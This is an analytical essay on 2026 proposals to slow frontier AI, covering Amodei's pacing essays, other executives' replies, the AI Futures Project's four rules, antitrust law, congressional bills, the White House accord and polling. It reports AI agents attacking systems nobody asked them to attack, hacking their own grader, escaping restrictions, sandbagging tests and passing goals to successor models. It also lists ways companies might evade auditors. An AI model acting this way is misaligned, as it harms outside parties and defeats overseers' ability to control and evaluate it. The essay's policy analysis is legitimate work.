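The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face hack, in which agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its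 own.

He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts, such as METR's staff, lasting access to its work, much as an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
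3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The evaluators would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who works in the building can notice what the company left out. Having evaluators there also addresses a weakness of the promises companies have made since 2023, which outsiders could check only against what each company chose to publish.

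Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He gave no target rate, so a company could endorse the plan without knowing how much it would have to slow down.

### What the other executives agreed to

Within nine hours that Saturday, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But they endorsed rather different things, as *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) explains.

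Altman said that AI progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. On this account, the slowdown is a side effect of safety work, so a company that found a much less costly way to monitor its models could return to full speed, even if governments and the public needed longer to adjust. Altman did match Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had already offered to work with other frontier companies on safety with or without government support.

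Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said "the details need working through". Earlier in the year he had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. The new body would write tests for dangers to national security, and the industry would probably have to pay for it. Testing a model does not limit how quickly a company builds the next one, so such a body would slow companies only if failing a test had consequences.

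Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." That summer he had suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each other's new models, because they understand the technology better than officials do and have a reason to find faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate faults if that would delay a rival's product. Musk's own AI company, by then part of SpaceX, was the only frontier developer missing from the employees' letter.

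Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown, arguing that each company already has the incentive to train its models safely because it faces "significant liability" if they do harm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that market forces were enough without new laws. Liability gives a company good reason to fix a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it gives too little protection against a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's worth, because the company would go bankrupt without paying them in full and the people killed could not sue.

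### A law with five principles

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law that would oblige every frontier company to do much of this. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had advocated similar steps across the industry. The law would have at least five elements:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess its alignment, monitoring and security each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
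2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
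5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block a model that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth element would turn the companies' if-then commitments into law and give officials the final decision. Officials could block internal use as well as public release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret rulings. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

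Anthropic took two of these steps by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

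Eli Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, have modelled how much such steps would delay more dangerous AI. In the table, "AI researcher" means a system that matches the best human AI researchers, and "AI worker" means one that can do nearly all white-collar jobs. The figures are medians from very wide ranges.

| Step | Delay to AI researcher | Delay to AI worker |
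|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week training delay, which sounds the most disruptive, sets dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days in the model, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The setback is probably small because Anthropic's other research continued, so the company can start the postponed run with better methods. A waiting period, by contrast, recurs with each new model and slows the process that worries Amodei most. The training delay may still be worthwhile if it prevents someone from stealing the AI model, a benefit that the estimate of days lost doesn't include.

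### What would make Anthropic stop?

In the second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds in brackets after the last reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

This is a conditional argument with hardly any detail about its trigger. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic had itself written in its June essay that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic's essay was about a pause by several companies, but the same questions apply equally when one company promises to stop.

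The trigger, read literally, is a belief that safe AI is impossible, and almost no single event could establish that. If a model attacks its surroundings, its makers have failed to make it safe, but they can always reply that they will do better next time. Amodei thinks the agents in the Hugging Face hack could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable, yet he took the incident only as a reason to slow down. Anthropic would never stop if he treated a worse incident the same way.

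Whether safe AI is possible is also the wrong test for a company in a race. Suppose researchers could make superintelligence safe with 20 years of work, but the leading companies will build it in three. Safe AI would be possible, so Amodei's condition would let Anthropic continue, even though the AI it was about to build would be unsafe. It would be more useful for Anthropic to promise to stop unless it expects to have the necessary safeguards by the time the model is ready.

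Some evidence could still count against Amodei's belief, because he predicted in September that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. The prediction would have failed if companies got that time and their best models still attacked systems unasked, or had only learned to behave during tests. Amodei could also say how much risk he would accept. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but one reader might take that to mean 2% and another 0.01%, and they would stop development at quite different points.

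Under this promise, Anthropic decides whether to stop. Embedded evaluators would see much of the same evidence and could report that they disagreed, but they could not make the company stop. Stopping the company has also become more expensive. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that its stock market debut on 19 November raised a record $81 billion. The proposed law would be a better safeguard than the promise because an official with no stake in Anthropic would make the decision.

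Anthropic stated its position on stopping in three different ways during 2026.

| Month | Anthropic's position | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| February | It must delay a highly capable model only if it is clearly ahead or every close competitor has strong safeguards | Yes |
| June | It expects that it would slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so | Yes |
| November | It would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely | No |

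The positions are compatible if the November promise applies only when disaster looks so likely that a careful builder is no better than a careless one. Rivals would then no longer be a reason to continue. But the board and the safety staff work from the written policy, which Amodei's remark does not change.

It is also unclear why a pause would be infeasible if a slowdown is feasible. Both require rivals to comply and somebody to verify that they do. A pause may be easier to verify, because inspectors would not have to distinguish permitted progress from forbidden progress. Amodei is more convincing when he argues that a slowdown sacrifices less, since companies would keep improving their models and the United States would be more likely to stay ahead of China.

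### Four rules for American companies

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week after the employees' letter, proposes four rules the federal government could impose on American AI companies. The group thinks the government could require some form of pacing almost immediately, with little preparation. It suggests starting with the simplest rule, then moving to either the second or the third, which are better but more demanding.

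| Rule | Enforcement | Possible evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones | Companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers, and auditors check | Preparing training data for use after the pause |
| Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors inside each company check the shares, and tests of the models show whether progress has slowed | Having a customer produce training data and buying it back, or making models underperform in tests |
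| Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors examine what newer models are doing | Passing off AI research as other work |
| A maximum risk of catastrophe, such as 1% a month | Several outside assessors, with employee-level access, estimate each company's risk | Putting pressure on the assessors or hiding evidence from them |

The AI Futures Project treats the pause as a stopgap. While it lasts, engineers could not train a stronger model, but they could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, which would help them later.

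The minimum shares let a company keep earning money. If it uses 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety, only 5% is left for improving capabilities, compared with about half in Gan's scenario. But safety research and capability research overlap, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish their safety work, including most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then fund the work alone and share the results with its competitors.

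Companies won't want to use their best models and methods in experiments they must publish, and safety research on weaker systems may be less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of 5%, allowing approved redactions, and raising the share once the arrangement works. To close the gap for purchased data, it would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on what their customers type. It would prefer auditors with extensive access to check compliance with both these bans and the shares, although it thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough to verify the shares if the penalties were harsh.

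The amount of computing power in a given share also grows with the company's total. If the total quadruples in a year, as in Gan's scenario, 5% of the new total is as much as 20% of the old one. The government would have to keep raising the minimums or set a limit in absolute terms. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring how capable the models are and adjusting the shares accordingly. A company might then train its models to do badly on those tests. Auditors could look for signs of this in the training records, or train the models further on the tested tasks to bring out their real ability.

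The rule about older models is similar to Amodei's waiting period but stricter, lasting nine months instead of 60 to 90 days. It would have little effect unless AI is greatly speeding up AI research, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have little reason to object. It would also give the public a new model before the company's own researchers could use it in their work, and delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. But auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. If a programmer asks a new model to speed up software that turns out to be used in training, that use arguably breaks the rule. Exemptions for testing and safety would be sensible but would give companies more room to mislabel their work.

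### How much risk a month?

The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best of the four rules in principle, because it rewards safety itself. A company that chose a safer but less efficient design might earn permission to go faster under a risk limit, but would gain nothing under the other rules. If auditors caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the company would have to withdraw the model or fix the problem rather than just slow down.

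The example limit of 1% a month allows a large total risk. Three companies that each run a 1% risk every month for 17 months run it 51 times, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or about 40%. That matches the target in the AI Futures Project's example, where regulation lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The group admits that the limit is "enormously high" and notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

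The arithmetic is correct, but only for a period of about 17 months. The example uses the stretch of AI progress that Gan modelled, which takes 18 months at full speed and longer if companies slow down. If regulation extended it to 30 months, three companies each running a 1% risk a month would reach a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the government would have to lower each company's monthly limit to about 0.57%. A monthly limit should therefore come with a limit on the total, or companies could comply every month and still run far more risk than intended.

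Nobody can measure such risks to within half a percentage point. The government would be averaging the assessors' educated guesses, and companies would press for low ones. A government could also use the rule against a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Limits on computing power are cruder, but a breach is much easier to prove.

### "Not far enough"

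The next day, Lifland published the group's reply to the second essay, calling the essay a step in the right direction, "but not far enough". The group supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and accepts that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Such decisions would involve contested judgments, but the alternative is to let each company weigh the public's safety against its own plans.

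The main disagreement is about time. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. In August it estimated that lead at about four to eight months. It expected China to need roughly a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models and methods. American rules alone could therefore gain about a year.

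The reply recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Because they could resume without proving that AI is safe, this pause would be easier to end than most of the halts discussed so far. It would also shrink the lead that makes China willing to bargain, and Lifland's group would be relying on its estimate of how quickly China could catch up.

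The group also disagrees with Amodei's fifth principle, which depends on judging whether safety has kept up with capabilities. For now it prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. This is a change of emphasis since August, when it called a well-run risk limit its best guess at the ideal system but warned that one would take time to prepare. A cap is cruder but probably more useful, because it can work now. The assessors needed for a risk limit do not yet exist, and AI is advancing so quickly that the limit could come too late.

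Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. The objection is fair, since nearly everything else in Amodei's essay depends on that claim. If alignment needs one or two more years, Amodei's measures might be about right. If it needs ten, they are far too weak, and so is any plan that only the United States adopts. Lifland's group has not shown that alignment will take many years, but if the group is wrong, the benefits of AI are delayed, whereas if Amodei is wrong, the mistake might be impossible to correct.

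### Should AI companies set their own limits?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubted that a company winning the race should decide how to run it. Karpf's newsletter summary, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds as evidence that Amodei called for a slowdown but wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut. It also notes that he compared METR's evaluators to bank supervisors, who have an effect only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them.

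The comparison with banks is the better criticism. If METR finds that Anthropic has broken a commitment, it can tell the public, but then it depends on customers, staff and politicians to care. The stock market debut is weaker evidence, since a company can sell shares and still obey a limit on how fast it develops AI, but the debut does give many more people a financial interest in Anthropic developing AI faster.

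Much of Karpf's argument supports the law that Amodei proposed ten weeks later, which would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. But the conflict of interest remains, because Anthropic's chief executive is still choosing which rules to recommend. Lawmakers should check whether the thresholds and waiting periods suit Anthropic. Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed pacing and embedded evaluators but said that a handful of companies should not control the effort.

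Amodei defends voluntary action as a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take an interest. OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators, made within days of Anthropic's, fits this account. However, practices spread most easily this way when they require little sacrifice, and a long slowdown would require a great deal. Mowshowitz adds that the method works best only if Anthropic stays near the front, which speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

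### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Some also suspect that leading companies want rules that keep others out. In August the investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that whether regulation helps or restrains big companies "really depends" on what it consists of. He said that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

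A rule that applies only to the most capable models should help the companies trailing the leaders. Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, and a speed limit halves the leader's progress for a year. The leader makes six months' worth of progress while the follower makes twelve, so the follower catches up. Americans worry that China would catch up in the same way, so critics cannot easily argue both that a slowdown would entrench the leaders and that it would let everyone else overtake them.

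The leading companies might still gain at their customers' expense. If they all slow down together, each roughly keeps its position and spends less on training its next model. Under the AI Futures Project's 70% rule, companies would have more computing power for serving customers, so prices might fall, but customers would wait longer for better models. Some safety rules also cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A newcomer that has just reached the frontier would have to admit evaluators and write risk assessments before it had much revenue.

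The objection is therefore stronger against some rules than others. Lawmakers have good reason to distrust a licence that every developer must obtain, or a standards body that the leading companies fund and staff. A limit on the few companies with the strongest models gives others a chance to catch up, though it would have to cover them too once they did.

### Could a slowdown be illegal?

A joint slowdown may break American antitrust law, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, a test called the rule of reason. But courts automatically condemn a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, and a promise by several AI companies to stop developing new models looks much like one of those.

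Safety may not be a defense under the Sherman Act. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the Act's basic policy, which assumes that competition is good. A court might be more sympathetic to companies trying to avoid a catastrophe that would fall mostly on people who are not their customers, but a company's lawyers can't count on that, and a company that loses must pay three times the damages.

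How much a company risks depends on how firmly it commits itself. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a model that fails a safety test leads other developers to pause work on similar ones:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend but still makes one company's failure limit another's output.
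- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, a court could condemn it automatically.

The features that would make a pause hold, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are therefore also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. In the models of racing firms, restraint is most stable when each company can see what the others are doing and respond, but antitrust law gives companies a reason to avoid monitoring and responding to each other in this way.

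On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's first essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint is based on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

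Those statements are weak evidence of an agreement. Four executives can reach similar conclusions after the same alarming incident, and these four endorsed different versions of pacing. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's training delay also came at different times and for different stated reasons. But a company may spend heavily defending a lawsuit it eventually wins, and the threat of one could discourage even lawful talks about safety.

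An antitrust waiver would remove the threat, and some senators tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Few others have supported the companies on this point. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

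The companies may not need a general waiver for most of what they want to do. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the contributing antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reduce the legal risk to companies of sharing test results or reporting dangerous behaviour to each other. It would help less with an agreement on how fast to develop AI, because such an agreement comes closest to limiting output. Even with guidance, subscribers and state governments could still sue.

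Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to order companies to stop when their models cross certain thresholds, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors. Amodei's proposed law and the AI Futures Project's four rules would both avoid the problem this way. A law would also supply the penalties that Karpf finds missing. Until Congress passes one, the legally safest slowdown is one that a company undertakes alone, like the one Anthropic announced in November. But Anthropic warned in its June essay that a pause by one company would mainly change which company was in front.

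## Political support and opposition from left to right

Amodei's law and the AI Futures Project's four rules would both need the federal government to act. Many American politicians and voters want to slow or stop AI, but some fear extinction while others fear unemployment, higher electricity bills or what chatbots do to children. Each fear leads to a different version of the argument for halting AI development if it proves harmful, and often to a different kind of halt.

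### Sanders and the left

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, made three proposals in six months. The first, in March 2026, was a moratorium on new data centres. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) would ban building or upgrading any site that develops or runs AI "at scale", a term it does not define. It would also cover sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Sanders would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, making it harder for companies to build abroad instead. Gizmodo expected Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to introduce a companion bill in the House (*Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction*).

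The draft bill is mostly about jobs, energy and the power of technology billionaires, though Sanders also quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes people out. The bill would be a weak response to that danger because it would halt only the construction of data centres, and companies could keep training stronger models in the ones they already had.

In June, Sen. Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public half ownership of the largest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. This proposal does not require a halt, because if the problem with AI is who owns it, a government can change the owners and let development continue.

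By September, Sanders' main argument was loss of control. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, they cited the OpenAI agents that broke out of their restrictions in July, and Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". They also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their models became too dangerous, and said no company had taken meaningful steps to honour them. That was unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August. But Anthropic had already dropped the promise they quoted, which supports their case for a law that companies cannot rewrite.

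Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two halts:

- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** A company that broke it would face the "corporate death penalty", and a person up to 20 years in prison.
- **A pause on advanced AI.** It would last until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

The ban may cover far more than its name suggests. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well decide that the best existing models already qualify, in which case the new agency would have to supervise their destruction. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to what people usually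 fear.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the present course. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

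### The populist and religious right

Many conservatives share Sanders's distrust of technology companies. Steve Bannon, who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, has long attacked technology billionaires as "techno-feudalists". He and Sanders attended the same AI conference in September 2026. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, told the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025 that AI threatened working people and that only humans should drive cars and trucks. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who shares this worry and imagines self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night.

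Religious conservatives also raise a moral objection, largely separate from concerns about jobs or accidents. In January 2025 the magazine First Things published *A Future for the Family*, whose signatories welcomed innovation but wanted conservatives to oppose technologies that undermine human goods such as family life. Johnnie Moore similarly objects that superintelligence is immoral. Pope Leo XIV, who is not part of the American right, expressed a similar concern in May 2025 when he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

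Conservative interest in the subject does not always mean support for a halt. Day's article in The American Conservative, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (2026), covered Amodei's September essay and reported the calls for a slowdown without taking a side.

These positions lead to different halts:

| Main fear | The conditional argument | Halt it would justify | What could end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
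| Loss of control | If people could not control an AI, nobody should build it | A ban on superintelligence, or a pause in training | Good evidence that people can control it |
| Unemployment | If AI would take people's work, companies should not use it to replace them | A ban on some kinds of automation | Secure jobs or a share of the profits |
| Electricity bills and pollution | If a data centre would harm its neighbours or the climate, nobody should build it | A moratorium on construction | Cheaper and cleaner power |
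| Harm to children | If chatbots would harm children, companies should not offer them to children | An age limit | Safer products |
| Loss of human dignity | If AI would take the place of human beings, it is wrong to build it | A ban on superintelligence | Possibly nothing |

### Bills in Congress

Four bills would halt some part of AI development or use. Hawley wrote two of them with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

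| Bill | What it would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Deploying the most advanced models without taking part in a federal testing programme | Introduced September 2025 |
| GUARD Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Offering AI companions to children | Introduced October 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Announced March 2026 |
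| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced AI temporarily | Unveiled 23 September 2026 |

None of these bills had become law by 30 October, when *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that Congress had passed no federal AI laws. Only the Sanders and Casar bill would stop companies from training stronger models. The testing bill has the closest purpose, but a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally before its deployment rule applied.

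### Trump and the race with China

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, reporters asked Donald Trump about slowing AI down. He replied that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He accepted the possibility of guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

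He was making two separate arguments. One is that the United States should not slow down if doing so would let China win. The other is that the harm will not occur, which rejects the second premise of the case for a halt. This second argument is weaker, because by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so a small version of the feared loss of control had already happened. Those incidents do not show that AI will cause extinction, but they make "won't happen" hard to defend as a general answer.

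The argument about China predates Trump's presidency. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described AI as a race with China in 2016, according to ArcaMax. If the argument is right, it is a reason for the United States not to halt without China, but it leaves open whether both countries should halt together. Sanders accepts the need for an agreement and compares it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

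### Other opponents of a halt

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, would rather have companies restrain themselves. In effect, he thinks the company that built a dangerous model should fix it without a government order. A company could still choose to stop under this approach, as OpenAI did three times in 2026, but nobody could force it to.

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue that if AI would save lives, delaying it kills people. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that preventing AI which could have saved lives "is a form of murder". This argument includes the harm of delay from the expected-value test but omits the risk of continuing, so it cannot justify any halt. Yet an accelerationist can favour a short delay. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI,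 smooth AI is fast AI". Someone who wants the benefits soon should accept a wait of a few months if it prevents a disaster that would stop research for years.

Defenders of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, oppose rules that would leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. In a 2023 statement organised by Mozilla, researchers including Yann LeCun called it naive or dangerous to think that only tight, proprietary control could prevent large-scale harm. The risk of concentrating control is a good reason to oppose a licence that only rich companies could obtain, but a ban on superintelligence would bind those companies too. The Sanders and Casar bill raises a more practical problem for open models because it covers systems that people could easily modify to reach a banned ability. A developer might therefore be responsible for what strangers could do with a model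 after downloading it.

Other critics think the talk of catastrophe is mostly hype. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that promises of salvation and warnings of doom both make the technology look more powerful than it is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and would rather make institutions more resilient than restrict who may build AI. On these views, regulators should restrict products that harm people, which might justify withdrawing a faulty hiring tool but not halting research. The incidents of 2026 count against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell their models, since a reputation for software that attacks strangers is unlikely to attract customers. They count less against the prediction that AI will spread slowly, because a model can be very capable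 before most organisations know how to use it.

### The White House accord

Trump's main response to the summer's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

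1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

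The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties, though it leaves room for Congress or regulators to write the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The title is misleading because the accord does not restrict superintelligence in the usual sense of the word. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If that usage spreads, a proposal to "ban superintelligence" will sound like a proposal to ban every chatbot, which will help its opponents.

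Signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". It also cites a New York Times report from that day that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

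That report points to the accord's main weakness. OpenAI's staff had raised the alarm, and the failure came when the people in charge had to act on it. The accord would usefully add more people to raise alarms, including outsiders. But it has no trigger for a halt and no penalty, and the last layer is a committee of the company's own directors. The company would promise to fix the problem if an auditor found that a model was out of control, but not to stop training in the meantime.

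European law is stronger on this point. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine companies that refuse. This power covers the European market and does not stop companies from training models elsewhere. In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties were still asking for such rules.

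### What voters want

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate it. Only 17% expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years. But wanting more regulation is very different from wanting a halt, and support for a halt depends heavily on what pollsters ask.

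Some pollsters ask only about speed or safety, as in the polls reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) and *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), and by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Others mention rival countries, as in the polls reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). The table paraphrases their questions.

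| Question | Date and sample | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast is AI developing? | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Labow |
| Should companies build superintelligence? | Late September 2026, 1,000 registered voters | 58% opposed | Mousicos |
| Should development pause now until safety is proven? | Published October 2025, adults | Just under two-thirds in favour | Future of Life Institute |
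| Should AI development slow down or stop? | Published September 2026, Americans | Slow down but not stop | CBS News |
| Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | Published December 2025, registered voters | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid | Balara |
| Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | A majority in favour | Swartz |
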